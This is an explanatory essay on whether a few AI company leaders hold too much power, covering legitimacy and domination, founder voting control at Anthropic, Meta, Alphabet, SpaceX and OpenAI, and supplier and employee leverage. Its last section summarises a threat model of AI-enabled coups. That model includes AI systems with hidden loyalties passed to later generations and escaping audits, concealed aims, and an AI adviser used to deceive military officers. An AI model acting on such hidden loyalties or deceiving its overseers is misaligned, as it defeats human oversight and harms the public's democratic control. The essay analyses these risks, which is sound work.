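# AI leaders' concentrated power and their claim to speak for society

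## What is in dispute, and what do the terms mean?

A few founders, chief executives and controlling shareholders direct the handful of companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Several of them say their work is for the good of humanity. People dispute whether these leaders hold too much power, and whether anyone gave them the right to decide or speak for everybody else. In an interview that aired in November 2025 on the American television programme *60 Minutes*, Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who had elected him and Sam Altman, chief executive of its rival OpenAI, and Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one."

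Just before that, Amodei had said he was "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies and a few people make these decisions, and had given this as one reason he wants regulation. *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'* (Rogelberg, 2026) records both remarks and the date. The exchange circulated again a year later, and *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* (2026), a column on the conservative American news site Townhall, wrongly places the interview in November 2026. The column also omits the remark about regulation, which makes his answer, "no one", sound like only an admission rather than part of an argument for outside rules.

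A *frontier AI company* is a company that trains AI systems at or near the highest level of capability, and *AI leaders* are the founders, chief executives and controlling shareholders of such companies. In early December 2026, Altman still heads OpenAI. He spoke as its chief executive at an Amazon conference that week, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). Amodei still heads Anthropic, which listed its shares on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November. Sundar Pichai runs Google and its parent company Alphabet. Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in August 2026, though many articles still give him that title. He now chairs the laboratory and is Alphabet's chief scientist, while Koray Kavukcuoglu runs the laboratory, according to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul*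 (2026). Mark Zuckerberg leads Meta, and Elon Musk leads xAI. China has frontier AI companies too, and the same questions apply to their leaders, though most of the public argument so far has been about the Americans.

### Three claims that often run together

Steven Boykey Sidley's column in the South African newspaper Daily Maverick, from early 2026, is a good specimen of the critics' case because so much of it comes at once. Sidley starts from a remark by António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, that the future of AI cannot be left to a few countries or "the whims of a few billionaires". He then complains that nobody held a referendum, and concludes that the public has a legitimate claim on how such systems are governed. Arguments of this kind tend to mix up the following claims:

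- AI leaders have too much power.
- AI leaders have no right to the power they have.
- AI leaders have no standing to speak for other people.

Each of these can be true while the others are false. An elected president who governs under emergency powers may have won her office fairly and be able to speak for the country, but she may still hold more power than any one person should. Or suppose the tenants of a building choose a neighbour to speak for them to the landlord, and he begins to fine people for noise. He has standing to speak for the tenants and little power, but he has no right to fine anyone.

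Sidley's column gives an example of a person who lacks only the standing to speak for others. It quotes Tristan Harris, a long-time critic of the technology industry, who said that about six people are determining the future of eight billion without their consent, and asked whether anybody had consulted the eight billion. Nobody asked them whether Harris should speak for them, either. He runs no frontier AI company, so the complaint about excessive power does not apply to him, but the complaint about standing might, since theories of representation differ on whether an advocate needs permission. His point may still be correct, because someone can be right about what is owed to other people without having any authority to speak in their name.

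The two sides disagree less about the concentration of power than the tone of the argument suggests. Amodei told an Indian podcast that power in the industry had become concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident", as Angelo reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (2026). Hassabis said in February 2025 that the people leading the technology carry "probably too much" responsibility. In September 2026 Altman named the concentration of power in a single person or company as one of two ways AI could go very badly, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). Altman conceded less than the other two, because he was warning against a future he hopes to prevent, while they were describing the present and themselves. A person can sincerely give Altman's warning while believing that his own company's power is about right.

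The sharper disagreement is over whether AI leaders have a right to that power. Townhall's column accepts that no one elected Amodei or Altman, but argues that no one should have. It says frightened voters would block most inventions, customers and competitors already punish bad products, and government exists to regulate the effects. It sees a role for votes in "deciding who holds power and how far that power reaches", but not in deciding what the future looks like.

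A critic could accept that whole sentence, because the critic's complaint is that whoever builds very advanced AI thereby settles who holds power and how far it reaches. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether training such a system is more like launching a product or taking public office. "Who elected you?" would be an odd question for a company launching a product, such as a carmaker. But if training the system is more like taking public office, the question is fair, and success in the market doesn't answer it, because markets reflect customers' choices and many of the people affected never bought anything.

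Cooper also conflated voting on a technology with voting for a person when he said that nobody had voted on "this massive societal change" and then asked who had elected Amodei. Sidley wants something put to the vote but admits that he has no idea what the question on the ballot paper would be. This is a difficulty for him, but not a decisive one, because elections and referendums are only some of the ways people can give or refuse permission.

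Some critics go further and say the leaders' conduct shows contempt for society. That is a charge about the leaders' attitude, and none of the three claims implies it.

### Legitimacy, authorisation, accountability and domination

The word *legitimacy* has two senses. Philosophers mostly use it to mean that a person or institution has the right to hold and use power over others. Social scientists often use it to mean that people believe the person or institution has this right. People may believe that a popular usurper has the right to rule when he doesn't, and half the country may regard a fairly elected government as fraudulent even though it has that right. The difference matters whenever someone cites a survey. A poll in which most people trusted an AI company would be good evidence that people believe in its right to act, but much weaker evidence that it has that right, particularly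 if the company had shaped what those people knew. From here on, "legitimacy" means the right itself unless the text says otherwise.

Amodei used the word in roughly that sense in November 2026. The news site Axios had reported that some people inside Anthropic think sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over some of society's decisions, a transfer called *handover*. Amodei called it absurd to attribute the idea to him. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", as Castro reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), and that society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. Altman and Alexandr Wang of Meta have also warned against a handover or a loss of human control, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*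 (2026). The view that people rather than machines should decide leaves open which people should do so.

Legitimacy is also different from competence. Townhall argues against the critics that a vote can make a decision legitimate without making it wise. Amodei or Altman may understand AI better than any legislature does. That would be a reason to listen to them, but it would not by itself make their decisions legitimate, just as a surgeon's expertise does not replace the patient's consent.

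*Authorisation* is the act by which people give someone the standing to speak or decide for them, as they do when they vote, hire a lawyer or sign a power of attorney. It always has a scope. A company's directors authorise its chief executive to run the company, and shareholders elect the directors (though at some companies founders hold enough votes to outvote everyone else). These authorisations don't extend beyond the company's own affairs. When Amodei said "no one", he was conceding only that the public had never authorised him. It would take a further argument to show that he lacks the right to run Anthropic.

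*Accountability* is the duty to explain decisions to the people they affect, who can reject or correct those decisions or remove the person who made them. It comes after a decision, whereas authorisation comes before, and a person can have one without the other. A judge with life tenure is properly authorised but has very little accountability for her rulings. A passer-by who takes charge at a road accident has no authorisation, but may have to answer for what he did.

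Much of the defence of AI leaders rests on their accountability, which is partly an empirical matter. Townhall says that they answer to the market and to government. According to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test their systems for safety when the *60 Minutes* interview aired, so the companies and their leaders largely policed themselves. In February 2026, Rogelberg reported that there were still no federal rules on AI safety, but that 38 states had transparency and safety measures of some kind. Defenders can cite those state laws, but the laws are weak evidence that government holds these companies to account for decisions that affect the whole world.

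Political philosophers use *domination* to mean being subject to another person's power to interfere at will, even if that person uses the power kindly or never uses it. The traditional example is the slave of a gentle master. The master may never hurt him, but the slave lives well only because the master happens to be gentle, and he has to keep the master that way.

This definition explains why good behaviour by AI companies does not satisfy all of their critics. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports OpenAI's statements that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 to do safety work, at a "real competitive cost", and that it would sooner give up on superintelligence than build a version that cost people control of their future. Even if the pause was wise and the promise is sincere, OpenAI by its own account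 chose to pause, and it could choose to start again. Someone who worries about domination objects to people having to depend on OpenAI's choices. A rule that OpenAI could not waive might address that objection, but a second voluntary pause would not.

The concept can apply too broadly, since nearly every employer or landlord has some power to interfere in other people's lives at will. The charge has particular force against AI companies only if the possible interference is grave and hard to escape, which depends on what the technology turns out to do. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* calls for a balance in which no small set of actors "can dominate the rest", and says that no one company or oligopoly should control the economy or the basic architecture of society. This is close to the philosophers' language, since the test is what someone could do, whatever they intend.

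### AGI, superintelligence and the leaders' own predictions

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Neither term has an agreed test, and the leaders' descriptions vary considerably. In March 2025 Time magazine reported that Altman and Musk expected systems within four years that could do most cognitive work, meaning any job that needs only a laptop, at least as well as people. Amodei compared what he expected by 2030 to a new country full of highly intelligent people. Musk distinguished a system smarter than the smartest human from a later one smarter than all humans combined, which he expected around 2029 or 2030.

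These differences matter because companies make promises using these terms. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* states the company's mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". How much that commits the company to depends on what counts as AGI and who decides when it has arrived. In November 2026 Altman proposed limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people, and wrote that "society will have to decide" how large a gap is acceptable. To measure this, OpenAI favours *perplexity*, a score for how well a language model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Such a score could show that a model had exceeded a limit, but people would still have to choose the limit, and "society" is not a body that can meet and vote on it.

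The leaders' predictions are also why people argue about AI companies differently from most large industries. A few executives run the biggest oil, car and drug companies too, but they do not usually announce that their product may replace a large part of human labour and could kill everyone. Amodei said in 2025 that within five years AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment up sharply. He and Altman have since softened their warnings about jobs, according to Fortune (2026), and Amodei now calls AI a multiplier of output. The warnings about extinction have lasted longer. In 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Musk said in February 2025 that he saw a 20% chance of human "annihilation". IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper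 He Fears AI* reports that in September 2026 Amodei refused to give a single number, saying that the danger depends on what companies and governments do next. But he largely agreed with a former Anthropic researcher who had warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Some people in Silicon Valley think that Amodei exaggerates the risks to help his business. If they are right, his forecasts are poor evidence about AI, but he is still telling the public that his industry is risking their lives, and they can reasonably ask who agreed to it. It is harder to press this question against Pichai, who said in 2025 that the biggest risk could be missing out, or Satya Nadella of Microsoft, who said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about AGI arriving, because a critic would first have to show that the danger exists.

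## How much control do a few people have over the leading AI companies?

In an ordinary company, each share carries one vote, so the owners of most of the shares can replace the board, and the board can fire the chief executive. None of the five companies discussed here works like this. Founders hold most of the ordinary shareholder votes at Anthropic, Meta, SpaceX (which owns xAI) and Google's parent company Alphabet, usually while owning a much smaller fraction of the shares. At OpenAI, a non-profit foundation appoints the board.

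### Ten votes a share at SpaceX, Meta and Google

Companies usually separate votes from ownership by issuing *dual-class shares*, some of which carry more votes than others. Suppose a company has 100 shares, and the founder's carry ten votes each while everyone else's carry one. If he owns 10 shares, he has 100 votes against 90, so he wins even if all the other shareholders vote against him. A founder who owns a fraction *x* of the shares has 10*x* votes to the others' 1 − *x*, so he can outvote them all once *x* is more than 1/11, or about 9.1%.

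A person who holds all the ten-vote shares can outvote everyone else with just over 1/11 (9.1%) of the company's shares, if every other share carries one vote. He needs more if other insiders also hold ten-vote shares, and less if the company has also issued shares with no votes.

Elon Musk merged xAI into SpaceX, so his control of SpaceX gives him control of the AI company too. Gill Whitehead, a visiting fellow at the Oxford Internet Institute, wrote in Mint in May 2026 that, according to SpaceX's filings for its stock market listing, Musk and other insiders had ten votes per share, and Musk alone had a clear majority of the votes. He can therefore choose the directors, who are the only people who can dismiss him. SpaceX also planned to use an exemption for "controlled companies", which frees it from the usual requirement to have an independent board and pay committee.

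Outside investors who can't win a vote might still sue or refuse to buy shares. Whitehead argues that SpaceX weakened both options. Musk moved the company from Delaware to Texas, whose business court is friendlier to directors, after a Delaware court voided his Tesla pay package (a ruling later overturned). A new Nasdaq rule also lets very large companies join the Nasdaq-100 index after 15 trading days instead of three months, so funds that track the index must buy the shares almost at once and can't hold out for better terms.

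Mark Zuckerberg holds about 61% of the votes at Meta with a little under 14% of the shares, according to its 2025 proxy statement (the document a company sends shareholders before its annual meeting). Nearly all his shares carry ten votes each. Out of every 100 Meta shares, his 13.6 carry about 136 votes and the other 86.4 carry about 86. He is also chairman and chief executive, and he can elect and remove the members of the board he answers to. Other shareholders can put proposals to the annual meeting. For years activists tried to raise children's safety there, and the company resisted. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). Outside shareholders bear most of that cost because they own most of Meta, although they never had the votes to change the policy.

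Alphabet has shares with ten votes, one vote and no vote. According to its annual reports, its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold slightly over half of the votes, though neither has a majority alone. Their ten-vote shares are only about 6% of all Alphabet's shares, but that is enough for a majority because nearly half of the total carry no vote. Page and Brin can therefore together elect the board, which can dismiss Demis Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, who makes many of Alphabet's public statements about AI. The question of what gives Pichai the right to make decisions about AI is thus partly a question about Page and Brin, who say much less in public.

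### Anthropic's founders and its trust

Anthropic had no founder's shares with extra votes until it prepared to list on the stock market in 2026. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion (Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*, 2026), and set aside up to a fifth of the offering for retail investors (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026). Those investors bought one of five classes of share, each with different rights under the prospectus that Anthropic published on 26 October and then amended. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, and Financial Express describe those rights as follows.

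| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company owned by seven co-founders | A single share with 50.1% of general votes | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | A single share that elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
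| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | On limited matters only | None |

A founder with ten-vote shares has to keep about a tenth of the company to stay in control. Anthropic's founders have to keep very little, because the company fixed the Class F share's voting power at 50.1% of all votes. If Anthropic issues a billion new Class A shares, the Class F share gains enough votes to stay at that percentage, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic* (2026). Lichtenberg calculates that a co-founder could give away 98% of his shares and keep his say in the company's decisions.

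Anthropic's seven founders own about 10% of the company but control 50.1% of the general votes, before counting the votes on their own Class A shares. The amended prospectus lists between 241 and 245 million Class A shares for each founder, or about 1.7 billion together. (These figures include some options and stock awards and, in Dario Amodei's case, some shares that he votes but other people own.) Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares into a public benefit fund, which Lichtenberg gives as about 5% of the company, implying a total of roughly 17 billion shares. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If they all do so, they will own about 2% of Anthropic and still control a majority of the general votes.

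Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and a majority decides. Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, points out that any four of the seven are enough. Some decisions need a larger majority. Four founders own about 6% of the company. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, would need two other founders to vote with them. If the founders can't agree, the Class F votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes, but seven people voting yes or no will always produce a majority unless someone abstains or has left. Dario Amodei's position is weaker than Musk's or Zuckerberg's in one important respect, because four of his co-founders can outvote him.

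The filing also shows that control of the company depends on who counts as a founder. Benjamin Mann has worked at Anthropic since January 2021, and the company acknowledges in the prospectus that people often call him a co-founder, but he is not a member of Founder LLC and has no part in its vote.

Anthropic warns Class A shareholders that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. A Los Angeles Times columnist went further in *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), writing that public shareholders will have "zero voice". That is close to true now but may not always be. Founders leave the LLC if they quit, die, sell too many shares or are removed for cause. If the LLC has fewer than three eligible members for 90 days in a row, a 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without payment. The Class A shareholders would then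 elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. This could be decades away, particularly since the founders' successors also count as members, according to The Straits Times' account of the draft filing.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created in 2023, is meant to check this concentration of control. It is a body of five people with no financial stake in the company's success. According to La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the trust elects three of the board's seven directors outright, and shareholders, with the founders in the majority, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) places Daniela Amodei on that committee. News reports commonly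 say the trust can elect most of the board, which is accurate but omits the consent requirement. Reuters' earlier report on the draft, which The Straits Times carried, simply gave the trust four seats.

The trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* (2026) notes, so it would have to act through the board, where removing him would take four of the seven votes. The founders elected three of the directors, including Amodei and his sister. If those three stood by him, the trust's three directors would need the vote of the seventh, whom the founders' committee approved. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told La Nación that trustees who disagree with the directors would have to go to the effort of removing them, and "may not be able to remove a majority". The seventh director might well vote against the founders in a crisis, but the trust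 has much less power if it needs the help of someone Amodei's co-founders approved than if it could dismiss him alone.

The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms. As of December 2026, four are publicly known: Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Whitehead says they must consult the chief executive about appointments. Nobody outside the company elects them, so the trust makes the founders answerable to a few more people but not to the public.

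It is less clear who could change the trust's powers. Shortly before the prospectus came out, loops, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, read the company's certificate of incorporation and found no way for other shareholders to override the trust (*Anthropic's corporate structure*, 2026). Converting the trust's Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of shareholder. But the trust agreement was not public, and loops presumed that it contained some way for a large majority of shareholders to dissolve the trust. Whitehead had already written that such a majority could do so without the trustees' consent. After reading the prospectus, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust can restrain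 the founders only while the employees do not side with them.

### OpenAI's foundation, and the week its board lost

OpenAI's staff sided with its co-founder Sam Altman when the board fired him in November 2023. At the time, a non-profit board controlled a for-profit subsidiary, and its directors had no legal duty to make money for investors. They said that Altman had lost their confidence, and reportedly acted in part out of concern about safety. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026). Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, and several venture capitalists also pressed for his return. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* (2024) reports that he was back as chief executive within five days and that two of the directors who had fired him resigned.

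The board had the legal right to fire Altman, but it couldn't run OpenAI without its employees, many of whom held valuable shares and stood to lose a great deal if the company collapsed. A board's power to fire a chief executive is of little use if the company won't survive after he leaves. OpenAI's employees could credibly threaten its survival because a rich competitor was ready to hire them.

This episode alone doesn't show that boards can't remove popular founders. The directors gave the staff very little explanation. They might have won if they had set out their reasons and lined up a successor the staff respected.

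In October 2025, OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors have to weigh a stated public purpose alongside the interests of shareholders. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. OpenAI's non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove all of the corporation's directors, and through them the chief executive. On paper, this is a stronger check than Anthropic's trust has, because the foundation appoints the whole board and needs nobody's consent. Outside investors own most of OpenAI but do not choose its directors.

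The foundation's weakness is its board. Whitehead points out that it deliberately shares many members with the corporation's board, and that many of them joined after Altman's return. She infers that power increasingly lies with the chief executive. Because of the overlap, the foundation would mostly be judging decisions its own members had made, though this does not prove that the directors would protect Altman. The public cannot test the arrangement until the two boards have a reason to disagree.

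OpenAI's founders were already quarrelling over control in 2017. Musk, who co-founded the organisation in 2015 and left its board in 2018, sued it in 2024, claiming that it had abandoned its non-profit mission. Emails made public through the lawsuit show the founders negotiating in September 2017 over a for-profit company and who would run it. Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They acknowledged that he had said he didn't want this, but wrote that the way he negotiated suggested otherwise. They reminded him that OpenAI existed to prevent a dictatorship built on AGI, and that he himself feared Hassabis might create one. They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and how it connected to his political goals. Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop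 funding OpenAI unless the others committed to keeping it a non-profit.

These letters come from a negotiation in which each side had reasons to think badly of the other, so they are weak evidence of what Musk or Altman really wanted. They are better evidence of how the founders understood the stakes. Eight years before most of the public argument, the founders assumed that whoever controlled the company might control AGI. Sutskever and Brockman objected to a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose to, without claiming that he would. Philosophers make the same complaint about domination.

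The case went to trial in 2026, and the court dismissed it in May on procedural grounds, according to Mint. That leaves open whether OpenAI broke its founding promises. Musk now has the kind of control over SpaceX, and so over xAI, that Sutskever and Brockman did not want him to have over OpenAI.

### Does founder control protect the public or only the founders?

The companies' main argument for founder control is that investors might otherwise force them to put profit ahead of safety. Gadinis gives the example of Musk's purchase of Twitter. Its directors might have thought Musk was the wrong person to police a public forum, but his offer so far exceeded their advisers' valuation that their duty to shareholders obliged them to accept. A public benefit corporation could have considered factors besides price. Anthropic makes the same case by citing its own decisions. It restricted access to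 Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and it chose not to build image and video generators that would have made money, so that it could use its computing power for research and safety. An impatient investor might have objected to both decisions. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make AI systems safe and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, 2026).

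Founder control can also be defended on financial grounds. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, compared technology companies that have listed since 1980 with similar stocks. According to figures that Lichtenberg reports, companies with more than one class of share beat similar stocks by about 19 percentage points in the three years after listing, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This is some comfort to investors who worry that founders with no one to answer to will waste their money. But it may only show that the best companies can get away with giving investors fewer votes. The figures also measure returns to shareholders, so they have little bearing on whether the rest of the world is better off. Whitehead also concedes to the founders that most of the banks that failed in the global financial crisis had met the standards of good governance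 on paper.

She answers that founder control leaves the public relying on "a few founders' good intentions", and that an individual's judgment should not be the last line of defence. Anthropic concedes part of this by warning investors that the founders and the trust may have different interests from them, and that the structure could hinder attempts to remove directors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril* (2026) finds it paradoxical that the company is selling part of itself to the public while arguing for more concentrated control.

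Investor pressure is a good reason to keep votes away from investors, but a much weaker reason to give them to the founders. Anthropic could have given the 50.1% of votes to the trust without increasing investors' influence. Instead, the founders hold those votes and are expected to control the committee that must approve the trust's seventh director, which protects them from the trust as well as from investors. Anthropic's stated reason is that the seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", which is a claim about their character and judgment rather than about investors.

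A defender of the founders could reply that outsiders are no safer than founders if nobody can remove them. Fortune compares OpenAI's old board with the independent board of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose members, in one critic's view, could do what they liked however much it hurt the parent company, Unilever. The events of November 2023 also suggest that outsiders may be unable to use their powers if they lack the founders' standing with staff. These are real objections to giving a trust full control, but they would be a more persuasive defence of Class F if the founders' privileges ended after a fixed number of years unless shareholders renewed them. Public pension funds have been asking for this kind of limit at companies with dual-class shares.

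### Suppliers, staff, customers and rivals

Founders who can't lose a shareholder vote still depend on companies they don't control, most of all the makers of chips and the owners of data centres. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train advanced AI, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to make them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have roughly three-fifths of the cloud computing market. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has committed to spending about $800 billion on computing, and he expects it to need more.

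Some of the same companies own large parts of Anthropic. Under30CEO's *Anthropic IPO Prices Above Range in a Record Offering* (2026) puts Amazon's stake at nearly 15% and Google's at almost 14%, and Nvidia agreed to buy $10 billion of stock alongside the listing. Whitehead wrote in May that ultimate authority over Anthropic lay with its founders and these backers. The October prospectus makes that out of date on voting, since the Class N shares that Anthropic issues to its business partners carry almost no votes. But a supplier can have power over Anthropic without votes. Google, besides owning its stake, sells Anthropic computing and competes with it. Anthropic also depends on computing from xAI, another rival, under a contract with a 90-day termination clause, according to PitchBook (2026). The founders' 50.1% of the votes would not stop Musk from ending that contract.

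Investors have less leverage than suppliers. They can sell shares or decline to buy them, and either would hurt a company that constantly needs new money. But in November 2026 they ordered nearly seven times as many Anthropic shares as were available, and buyers competing that hard can't realistically demand votes. Going public may constrain the company more, by forcing it to disclose more. Gadinis expects this disclosure to matter as much as the formal mechanisms, because Anthropic will now have to answer questions from many people.

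Anthropic's large customers could also put pressure on it. Five of them provided a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές* (2026), so losing any one of them would hurt the company. They would presumably use that influence to get a cheaper or better product, which may or may not be what the public needs.

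Employees who can take their skills elsewhere have power however the company's shares are structured. The seven founders of Anthropic used it when they left OpenAI to start a competitor. OpenAI employees' threat to resign saved Altman's job in 2023, but a similar threat could also stop a chief executive from doing something his engineers think is reckless. This power is likely to be strongest while companies need many people with scarce skills to build their systems.

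Rival companies also limit one another. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX in June but warned that its lead might not last, particularly with Google planning to raise $80 billion for its own AI programme. This competition makes it harder for any one founder to dictate to customers, but it does much less to prevent power concentration, because so few companies can afford to compete. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time of its prospectus, and a newcomer would need similar funding and chips from the same suppliers. Having four or five founders check one another is better than having a single unchecked founder, but the public still has no vote over any of them.

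Open-weight developers come closest to breaking up this concentration of control. They publish the trained parameters of their models, so anyone with suitable computers can run and modify them. Several of the most active are Chinese. A founder who withholds a capability can't stop an open-weight rival from releasing something similar, and nobody can recall it after release. That is good news for someone worried only about concentrated power, but Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, sees a drawback. She told La Nación that Anthropic and OpenAI have made their models more cautious about dangerous questions, and wondered whether competition from Chinese models that "likely will tell you whatever you want" will lead them to rethink. Anthropic's founders can use the Class F share to refuse when other shareholders ask them to move faster, but they can't use it to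 control what competitors release.

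## How could advanced AI let a few people take power over everyone else?

Rulers depend on other people's cooperation, much as Sam Altman depended on OpenAI's employees, who saved his job in 2023 by threatening to leave. A president who wants to cancel an election needs soldiers to control the streets, officials to carry out the order and workers to keep the country running, and any of them may refuse. Most writing about AI and seizures of power starts from this dependence. If machines can do these people's work, a leader may no longer need their cooperation.

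A made-up example shows how much the number of people a plot needs could matter. Suppose a plot needs *n* people, and each refuses with probability 5%, whatever the others do. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.95ⁿ, which is about 0.6% for a plot that needs 100 people, 21% for one that needs 30, and 77% for one that needs five.

Real plots are often easier than this. Leaders choose helpers they trust, and one refusal rarely ruins the plot. If it can survive five refusals out of 100, its chance of success rises from 0.6% to about 62%. Soldiers also watch one another, and those who think the coup has already won will probably join it. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, according to *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar that the research organisation Forethought published in April 2025. The need for helpers has protected mature democracies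 much better. Coups are rare there, the report argues, because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same.

Copies of one AI system will tend to respond alike to the same order, so a million copies would count as roughly one person in the example above. If there is a 5% chance that the system refuses, the leader has a 95% chance of getting his way. But if it does refuse, he loses all million helpers at once, which could stop him. Much therefore depends on who decides which orders the system will obey.

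### Loyal machines, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

An *AI-enabled coup* is an illegitimate seizure of state power by a small group that relies on AI in place of human supporters. The three Forethought researchers are considering AI far stronger than any that existed when they wrote. It would surpass the best human experts at weapons design, planning, persuasion and hacking, and would control robots good enough to replace soldiers. They estimate that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or billions of such systems, assuming each needs about as much computation as a human brain. They identify three developments that would make a coup easier.

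One way is through a workforce of AI systems that openly obeys a single leader. This loyalty doesn't have to be hidden, because leaders have real authority and engineers have good reasons to build machines that respect it. In one of the report's scenarios, an army buys robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival country. The head of state insists that, as commander-in-chief, he should be able to give them orders. The engineers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict. He can then give an illegal order that human soldiers might have refused. The obvious remedy is to let the robots judge which orders are lawful, but many people would find that alarming too.

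A head of state has the best claim to this kind of obedience, since he has formal authority over both the army and the civil service. A general could get it from the forces below him, and the head of an AI company could get it from the systems that replace his engineers. The company head's control could matter outside the company too, because those systems might go on to build the ones that armies and ministries buy.

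This leads to the second development, hidden loyalty, in which an AI system might appear to serve the institution that uses it while secretly serving someone else. Forethought thinks the head of a leading AI company is the person most likely to arrange this, because the company trains the system. A government official, a senior employee or a foreign power might also try, but would first need access to the company's work. If AI systems had replaced most of the human engineers, few people would be left to notice. One generation of systems could then pass the loyalty on to the next long before an army considered buying one, so an inspection at the time of purchase might come too late.

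There is some evidence that AI systems could have hidden loyalties, because researchers have deliberately trained systems that conceal their aims until they can act on them. But in April 2025 Forethought judged such deception to be basic and easy to discover, and thought it would be very difficult to give a prominent system a hidden loyalty without anyone noticing. The experiments don't show that a concealed aim could survive a determined search, and detection methods will also improve.

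The third development is exclusive access to AI that is decisively better than everyone else's. If every group had equally good help with hacking and strategy, the groups could hold one another in check. But companies have sound reasons to withhold their most dangerous capabilities. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities. Most people would probably approve, but the restriction also meant that fewer people could use those abilities. A company's chief executive might demand a version without restrictions or monitoring because it would make him more productive. Employees would struggle to refuse, particularly if the founders control the board. A president or a general could make the same demand in the name of national security.

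Someone with such an advantage might use it to take over an army's machines, build their own force before anyone noticed, or stage a fairly traditional coup. In another of Forethought's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and a few plotters use it to tell all of them at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. This would manipulate what soldiers expect one another to do, and those expectations have protected democracies so far. The plotters wouldn't need to control the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other forces didn't intervene.

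Forethought worries about both company heads and governments, but a company head would need more to go right. To take over a country through hidden loyalties, he needs AI to replace his researchers, the loyalties to escape every audit, and the army to deploy the affected systems widely. A head of state who wants openly loyal machines needs only the army to deploy them widely and enough political strength to get his way on the command structure. The argument is therefore simplest for heads of state, which matters for proposals to put all advanced AI under one government project. Forethought warns that such a project would make a coup considerably easier, even though it might reduce other dangers by ending the race between companies.

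### Wealth and control of information

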